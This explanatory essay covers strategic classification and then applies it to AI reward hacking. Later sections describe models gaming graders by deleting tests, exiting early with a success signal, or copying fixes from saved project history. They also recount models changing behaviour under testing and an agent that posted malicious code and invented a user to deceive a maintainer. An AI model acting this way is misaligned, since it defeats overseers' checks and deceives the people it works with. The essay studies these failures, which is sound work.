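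The condition is easier to meet when some people switch from gaming to improvement, since they count toward *S* but keep their approval. In the paper's worked example, an approval is worth 0.5. A classifier trained on past data approves 87 of every 100 people, 16 of them wrongly, while the best strategic classifier approves 75 and makes no errors. People are better off on average under the strategic classifier once the harm from a wrongful approval reaches about 0.43, even though at that point a wrongful approval is still slightly better for them than a rejection.

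This is a case of incentive alignment, a match between what benefits users and what benefits the institution (unrelated to AI alignment). It relies on the model's assumption that applicants ignore the later loss when deciding whether to game. Applicants who foresaw the loss would game less, and the bank would have less need to protect them.

Lenders earn money from good borrowers and nothing from correct rejections, so Góis and colleagues let the institution prefer correct approvals. When a higher score makes people qualified, even a slight preference of this kind would lead the bank to choose a threshold of 5 over 7, because 5 produces more good borrowers.

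### What qualified people pay to prove it

If applicants can only game the score, the bank needs its threshold of 7. Qualified people between 5 and 7 then pay 1 on average and those above 7 pay nothing, which comes to 0.4 per qualified person. Milli and colleagues introduced this measure in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) and called it social burden:

*burden(h) = E[min c(x, x′) | y = 1]*,

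where the minimum is over all features *x′* that the classifier accepts.

With a single score, the bank can reduce the burden only by making more errors. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 halves the error to 10% but increases the burden from 0 to 0.1, and eliminating the remaining error adds another 0.3. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that higher accuracy means a higher burden, though Rosenfeld notes that their result applies only to a certain monotone setting. At worst, the burden on qualified people is almost as large as the benefit of being accepted, as in an example by Levanon and Rosenfeld where they start out nearly identical to unqualified people and have to set themselves apart.

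Using many features gives the designer more choice, because equally accurate classifiers can require different changes from people, some of them easier for those who are qualified. In 2021, Levanon and Rosenfeld used this freedom to add a penalty to their training loss, equal to the total burden on qualified people times an adjustable weight. They tested the method on credit card data, with simulated responses, and found that a mild penalty greatly reduced the burden with little or no loss of accuracy. In the tutorial, Rosenfeld reports that the burden can be halved without reducing accuracy. Penalties aimed at raising users' overall utility, or at giving rejected people a feasible way to get accepted, had similar results. The experiment shows that accuracy doesn't always require a heavy burden, though one dataset can't show how much choice designers have in other problems.

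### Users who want correct predictions

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) write that "not all strategic behavior is gaming", and object that the standard model portrays users as always trying to game the system. Users of a film recommendation service, for example, want correct predictions, so they may rate a few more films to help the service learn their taste.

They call a task incentive-aligned if some classifier does at least as well after people respond as the best classifier would if nobody responded. This is plausible because the service has data on many past users, while each user knows a little about their own taste. A straight line may fail to separate the films a group of users will like from those they won't, but succeed once the users adjust their profiles. Hiding the classifier would then be self-defeating, since people can help only if they know how it works.

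This definition counts only errors, not the effort users put into reducing them, so a service could meet it by making users do a lot of tedious work. How well users know their own taste also matters, since someone who is wrong about it will adjust their profile in the wrong direction.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

The causal account treats a change as gaming if it leaves the outcome *y* unaffected, but this assumes that *y* is the right outcome. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) criticize this assumption, arguing that calling a behavior "gaming" is a moral judgment that often depends on whether the evaluation itself is justified. They add society as a third player because an institution can also pursue its own interests at others' expense.

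Laufer and colleagues give the example of a law graduate from a modest background who takes golf lessons to get a job at an elite firm. If the firm values golf because it signals a privileged upbringing, the lessons defeat the purpose of its test, and they would count as gaming in a two-player model. But the graduate is a competent lawyer, and competence is what society wants law firms to look for. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the lessons can be seen as resistance to an unjust criterion.

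Causal analysis can classify the golf lessons as gaming or improvement only after someone has chosen *y*. If *y* is legal skill, golf is a spurious feature and the firm should drop it. If *y* is how well a new hire gets on with the current partners, golf may well be causal, in which case the lessons count as improvement. Laufer and colleagues also point out that grade inflation can suit both a university and its students while making grades less useful to everyone else, a harm that a two-player game doesn't include. They claim that their own model shows whose interests conflict, not that it settles such moral questions.

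Rosenfeld accepts part of this criticism. He closes his tutorial with several possible narratives about strategic classification, including that users game the system, that the system exploits its users, perhaps unintentionally, and that the two could cooperate.

### Social welfare as the objective

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, a position paper first released in 2025, propose a broader objective. They borrow it from welfare economics, which studies how to distribute limited resources among people with their own interests:

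*welfare = E[w(x) · u(x, y; π)]*.

Here *u* is what a person gains under a decision policy *π*, and *w* is the weight that a "social planner", such as a government or a company's management, gives to that person. Accuracy is a special case in which everyone has equal weight and gains 1 from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one. An institution that maximizes accuracy has therefore chosen whose benefit counts and how much, even if it never discussed the choice.

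This objective lets the bank choose between two equally accurate thresholds. When a higher score makes people qualified, applicants' average benefit after costs is 1.2 with a threshold of 5 and 0.8 with a threshold of 7. With equal weights, the bank should choose 5.

Rosenfeld and Xu mainly criticize strategic classification for treating users' behavior as an obstacle and correct predictions as the scarce resource, although the scarce resources in its standard examples are loans, jobs and university places. If the bank had money for only half of its applicants, it could not use the threshold of 5, which would attract 70% of them. Applicants would have to compete with one another, which would raise the threshold. The paper makes related criticisms of fairness research and of how developers tune language models. It also lists Goodhart's law among the economic failures that researchers should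 check for as routinely as overfitting.

Rosenfeld and Xu answer three objections:

- *More data and better methods will solve these problems in time.* They reply that scarcity is part of every social system, whatever its technology, but concede that they may turn out to be wrong.
- *Engineers can improve predictions while policymakers separately decide how to use them.* They accept that separate work is needed, but point to research on fairness, which arose because social concerns had to enter the training objective itself.
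- *Welfare economics has its own flaws.* It requires comparing benefits between people, often assumes rational behavior, and needs a central planner. They regard alternatives, such as Amartya Sen's focus on what people are able to achieve, as complementary.

The last reply is the weakest, because it leaves open how to measure *u* and who should set *w*. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) addresses the measurement problem for users who want correct predictions but value them differently. If a system asked people how much they valued a correct prediction, everyone would report the maximum, and training would treat them all alike again.

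Sadi and colleagues instead run an auction among the people in the training data. A higher bid gives a person's example more weight in training. Each person the classifier predicts correctly pays the smallest bid that would have secured a correct prediction, so bidding honestly is the best strategy. Later users pay nothing. For many common linear methods, the expected number of people who pay stays below a constant, no matter how large the training set is. But a bid in real money also depends on how much money the bidder has, so the auction does not settle how to weigh rich people against poor people.

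## Applying the lessons to AI systems that game their objectives

In strategic classification, people game a machine learning model. AI developers face a related problem, called specification gaming or reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended.

### What Rosenfeld has said about AI alignment

Rosenfeld has published little more than a paragraph on AI alignment, and it concerns users. Rosenfeld and Xu describe alignment as tuning language models to match human preferences better. They write that its purpose is to benefit users in general, but that most of the research treats it as maximizing a reward, usually a single number, though they acknowledge newer work with several objectives. They also object that the field has largely overlooked users' agency, for example that people choose which language model to use.

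Their list of economic failures includes Goodhart's law, but the strategic parties they consider are users and companies, such as a platform that profits from excessive use. They do not discuss a model that games its own training.

Rosenfeld appears to have made no public statement on specification gaming or on catastrophic risk from AI. His own list of papers includes *Instructed to Bias* (2024), on cognitive biases in language models, but nothing on either subject. The reading list for the *Seminar on Failures Modes in Machine Learning* (2025), which he teaches at the Technion, covers shortcut learning, adversarial attacks, strategic classification and performative prediction, but not specification gaming. Any lesson for AI systems in training is therefore an inference that others draw from his work.

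### A grader in place of a classifier

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a formula, or another model trained on human ratings. It corresponds to the bank's published classifier, and the model's outputs correspond to the applicants' features.

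Even the payoffs look alike. An applicant maximizes *h(x′) − c(x, x′)*. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes

*E[r(o)] − βD*,

where *r(o)* is the grader's score for output *o*, *D* measures how far the model's behavior has moved from where it started, and *β* sets the weight of that penalty. Gaming the grader pays if the extra score exceeds the penalty, just as gaming the bank pays if the approval is worth more than the effort.

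The bank has to estimate what a change costs its applicants, whereas a developer chooses *β*. This is of limited help because the penalty applies to both gaming and improvement, so a high *β* also blocks the learning that the developer wants. The difficulty of finding a loophole also discourages gaming, but the developer doesn't choose it, and it falls as models become more capable.

The bank's remedy of raising its threshold from 5 to 7 doesn't carry over to AI training. It works for the bank because applicants are qualified or unqualified before they respond, and because gaming can add only two points. A model in training has no fixed qualification, since training is meant to change what it can do. A trick can also earn full marks, so a higher pass mark wouldn't stop it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several such tricks from programming tasks, including deleting the tests and ending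 the program early with a success signal.

An AI system can game its objective without scheming. In *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that under Goodhart's law, a system selects whatever maximizes its measure, which may happen to be something the measure gets wrong. This involves no adversary hunting for the system's weak points. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from later research that the gap between measure and goal is a property of the measure, whatever the optimizer intends.

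Strategic classification captures the adversarial variant of the four Goodhart variants, but the extremal variant may matter more in training. An applicant stops at the threshold, while a model that is rewarded for every further increase in its score keeps going. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the model ends up producing outputs of a kind that was rare in the grader's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs.

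### Judging a grader by the behavior it produces

The bank's threshold of 5 made no errors until the bank published it. To test a grader, a developer should likewise look at the outputs of a model that has trained against it. Agreement between the grader and human judges on outputs from before that training is weak evidence that the grader is good.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show how far a reward can diverge from its intended goal. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and total words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

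| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among readable answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

During training, the average reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, so a developer who watched only that curve would have seen steady progress.

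A mismatch between the reward and the length limit explains the collapse. Longer responses earned more reward up to about 308 words, but the setup capped responses at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model learned to fill the available space, and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model learned to avoid answering or just ran out of room. The 65.7% figure rests on about 35 answers, so it doesn't show that the model's legal ability survived.

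Another reason for caution is that Goodhart's law is about good measures that go bad, and this measure was never good. The model barely beat chance at the start, and nothing in the reward depended on being right. A 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, comes closer to the law. As training went on, the score from a learned reward model kept rising, while true performance peaked and then fell. However, "true performance" was the score from another reward model that stood in for human raters.

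Auditing of this kind needs a second, better grader that isn't used in training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, four coding models train on 1,461 programming problems with a leaky evaluator, and the researchers check submissions with a strict one. The gap between the two pass rates indicates how much of the apparent success is gaming. Such a check is easy for programming contests because a strict evaluator exists. For a goal such as sound advice, the developer may have no better grader than the one used in training.

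### When the budget grows

Passing such an audit once is not enough. The bank's corrected threshold stopped working when applicants' budget doubled, and growing capability may have a similar effect on AI systems. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarizes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively, and true performance dropped sharply once capability passed a certain level. A sharp drop is worse than the bank's situation in one respect, because there are no small early losses to give some warning.

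Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this breaking point in advance. They point out that a trained model would deviate even from a perfect objective, because its capacity is limited, its data are finite and the optimization is only approximate. For instance, a vision model may learn to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them, and then fail on other backgrounds. The objective also never captures everything the developer wants. Because nobody can tell which of these gaps will lead to failures under strong optimization, Maier and colleagues want a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

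Their argument shows that developers can't rule out a collapse, but it doesn't show that one is likely. The harm from Goodhart's law depends heavily on how the errors are distributed, and it is small when they follow a normal distribution.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human ratings, is much more pessimistic. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him describing a takeover as a situation where AI systems make the decisions and people can no longer stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, connects this warning to training. Field writes that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

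Christiano's example was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. To complete its assignment, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then invented a user to persuade the project's human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano the same month. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for specification gaming to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The example of the growing budget would suggest the first of these views. The odds of an AI takeover also depend on how fast AI progresses and how governments react, which strategic classification doesn't address.

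Christiano also said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). The behavior a developer measures after training may then differ from what users get, which is a problem for anyone who judges a grader by the resulting behavior.

### Causes and symptoms of good work

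A classifier that relies only on causal features can benefit from larger budgets. The equivalent in AI training would be a reward that a model can raise only by doing better work, so greater capability would help the designer.

Citations and jargon are the equivalent of spurious features, because they accompany good legal writing without making an answer right. Sahoo and Shenk prove that if a model is rewarded for them and not penalized for leaving a question unanswered, it can maximize its reward by never answering. They propose rewarding correct answers, or at least rewarding the model for answering at all. The second option would be a poor substitute, since a model could earn that reward by guessing. Checking the form of citations didn't help either, because it could not establish whether the cases exist. Every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's responses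 passed the check.

Causal features are harder to identify for most AI tasks than for lending, where savings help cause repayment. Passing a test can result from a program being correct, but it doesn't make the program correct. A program that passes for some other reason earns the same reward.

*Coding or Cheating?* describes how this happens. Developers often build training tasks from real bug fixes in public software projects. They reset the project to its state before the fix, describe the bug to the model, and score its work with hidden tests that the original fix passes. The model can pass these tests by solving the problem itself or by finding the original fix in the project's files.

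*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models did this during early training and evaluation. On a task from Django, a framework for building websites, one model used a standard command to display the fix from the project's saved history, then changed the function to match. Other models copied the solution from leftover folders. The developers deleted the revealing history and the spare copies, and protected the test files from tampering. These repairs are worthwhile and make gaming harder, but passing the tests is still only a symptom of a correct fix. A more capable model may find a route that the developers missed.

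Proving theorems is one of the few tasks where passing a program's check gives the designer what they wanted, because a proof that passes is valid (provided that someone stated the theorem correctly).

### Hidden graders and private benchmarks

An institution that has already corrected for gaming usually loses accuracy when it hides its classifier. Hiding the grader from a model in training has a more basic problem, because reinforcement learning reveals what the grader rewards even if the model never sees a formula. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, some 15,000 scores were enough for the model to learn to fill nearly all the space it was allowed. The *Maco-RL* models likewise found solutions that their developers had not meant to provide.

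Secrecy looks more promising against the companies that build the models. These companies are strategic in the theory's full sense, because they choose what to train on, and a high place on a public leaderboard brings them customers and investment. *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who cares about every task that matters to society but knows only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for it. The researchers prove that no such set can guarantee the best outcome for society.

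Suppose the evaluator instead announces that it will draw one of its tasks at random and keeps the draw secret. The developer now does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the evaluator has never heard of. The loss to society is at most

*4B · TV(μ, π)*,

where *μ* describes how much each task matters, *π* is the developer's belief about what the evaluator might test, *TV* is the distance between the two, and *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. If the developer believes that the evaluator tests what society needs, the loss is zero.

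Every round of testing reveals some tasks, though. If each round reveals *k* tasks out of *N* in total, the bound on the loss after *t* rounds grows in proportion to *kt/(kt + N)* for a developer who starts with the right belief. With 400 tasks and 4 revealed per round, the bound reaches 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. With 32 per round, it reaches 44% after 10. Using fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes the scores noisier.

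Truong and colleagues propose to keep shifting the tests toward neglected skills. They simulated 200 rounds using the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark. The evaluator at first knew only tasks that required four of the eight skills. The developer's training drifted steadily further from what society needed when there were no corrections, but with corrections the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst policy was to publish everything and update rarely, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

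This seems to contradict Ghalme and colleagues' finding that opacity backfires, but the two models make different assumptions about effort. When loan applicants game a score, their effort is worthless to the bank, and uncertainty mostly causes qualified people to misjudge how much effort they need. Training for a task does improve the AI model at that task, so uncertainty leads the developer to spread useful work over more tasks.

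The evaluator in Truong and colleagues' model also publishes its scoring rule and the fact that it draws questions at random, withholding only the questions themselves. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) likewise favors open procedures without exposing the items in use. The advice against secrecy therefore applies to an evaluation's rules but not to its questions.

So far the support for private benchmarks is theoretical. Truong and colleagues concede that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that outsiders can't easily audit a private test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports another simulation, in which private test sets narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

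Evaluators also can't rely on gaming being too complicated. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines the minimum number of a leaderboard's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. No efficient method can find this minimum in the worst case, but the researchers could still compute it exactly for any specific leaderboard.

### Goals that training creates

When users of a film service want accurate recommendations, their strategic behavior helps the service. An evaluator can aim for a similar effect with AI companies by testing what the companies' customers need. A model that shared its designer's goal would be even more valuable, because it could point out what the grader had missed instead of exploiting it.

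But film viewers already have tastes when they start using the service, whereas an AI system's goals come out of training and may not match the reward the designer chose. Recommending an objective that both sides gain from therefore only restates the problem of AI alignment.

Developers can try to instill the right goals directly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers gave versions of the model "character training" meant to instill rules or values, then trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable graders. They measured gaming on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent specification gaming. The study used one fairly small model and rewards designed to be exploitable, but it suggests that instilling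 good values in one stage of training does little to prevent gaming if the next stage rewards something else.

Giving a model the same goals as its developer would also leave out the user's interests. If the developer profits from overuse, a perfectly obedient model will encourage it. This is an example of Rosenfeld and Xu's complaint that alignment research overlooks the people who interact with the system.

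### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A prediction can also influence the event it is about, and a system may then score better by changing the event than by predicting it honestly. Krueger and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a learning system can have hidden incentives to shift its own data. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues studied how to reward honest predictions when those predictions affect the outcome.

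To see how the incentive arises, suppose a system announces the probability *p* that a product will sell out. Shoppers rush to buy if the number is high, so the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The only forecast that comes true is 0.5. Now suppose the system's penalty is the squared error, a standard choice that normally rewards honesty. Its expected value works out to

*0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)*.

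This is 0.25 at the honest forecast of 0.5, which is the worst score available. A system gets the best score, 0.20, by announcing either 0 or 1. Both forecasts are false, since the actual probabilities are then 20% and 80% respectively, but they make the outcome more predictable, and that gain outweighs the penalty for being wrong.

In the terms of performative prediction, 0.5 is the stable forecast, while 0 and 1 are optimal. Retraining does well here, although it left the bank stuck at a threshold of 6. If the system starts with a forecast of 0, the product sells out 20% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 0.2, then to 0.32, and gradually toward 0.5. The system never steers the shoppers because each round of retraining takes the latest data as given. Training it on the consequences of its own forecasts would instead push it toward 0 or 1.

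Maier and colleagues expect such feedback to grow as AI systems gain influence, and note that it can arise within a single training run as well as between retrainings. Their example is a recommendation system whose suggestions change what users do. If its developer rewarded it for accuracy over months of use, it could improve its score by making people's tastes narrower and easier to predict. Maier and colleagues leave this feedback out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary.
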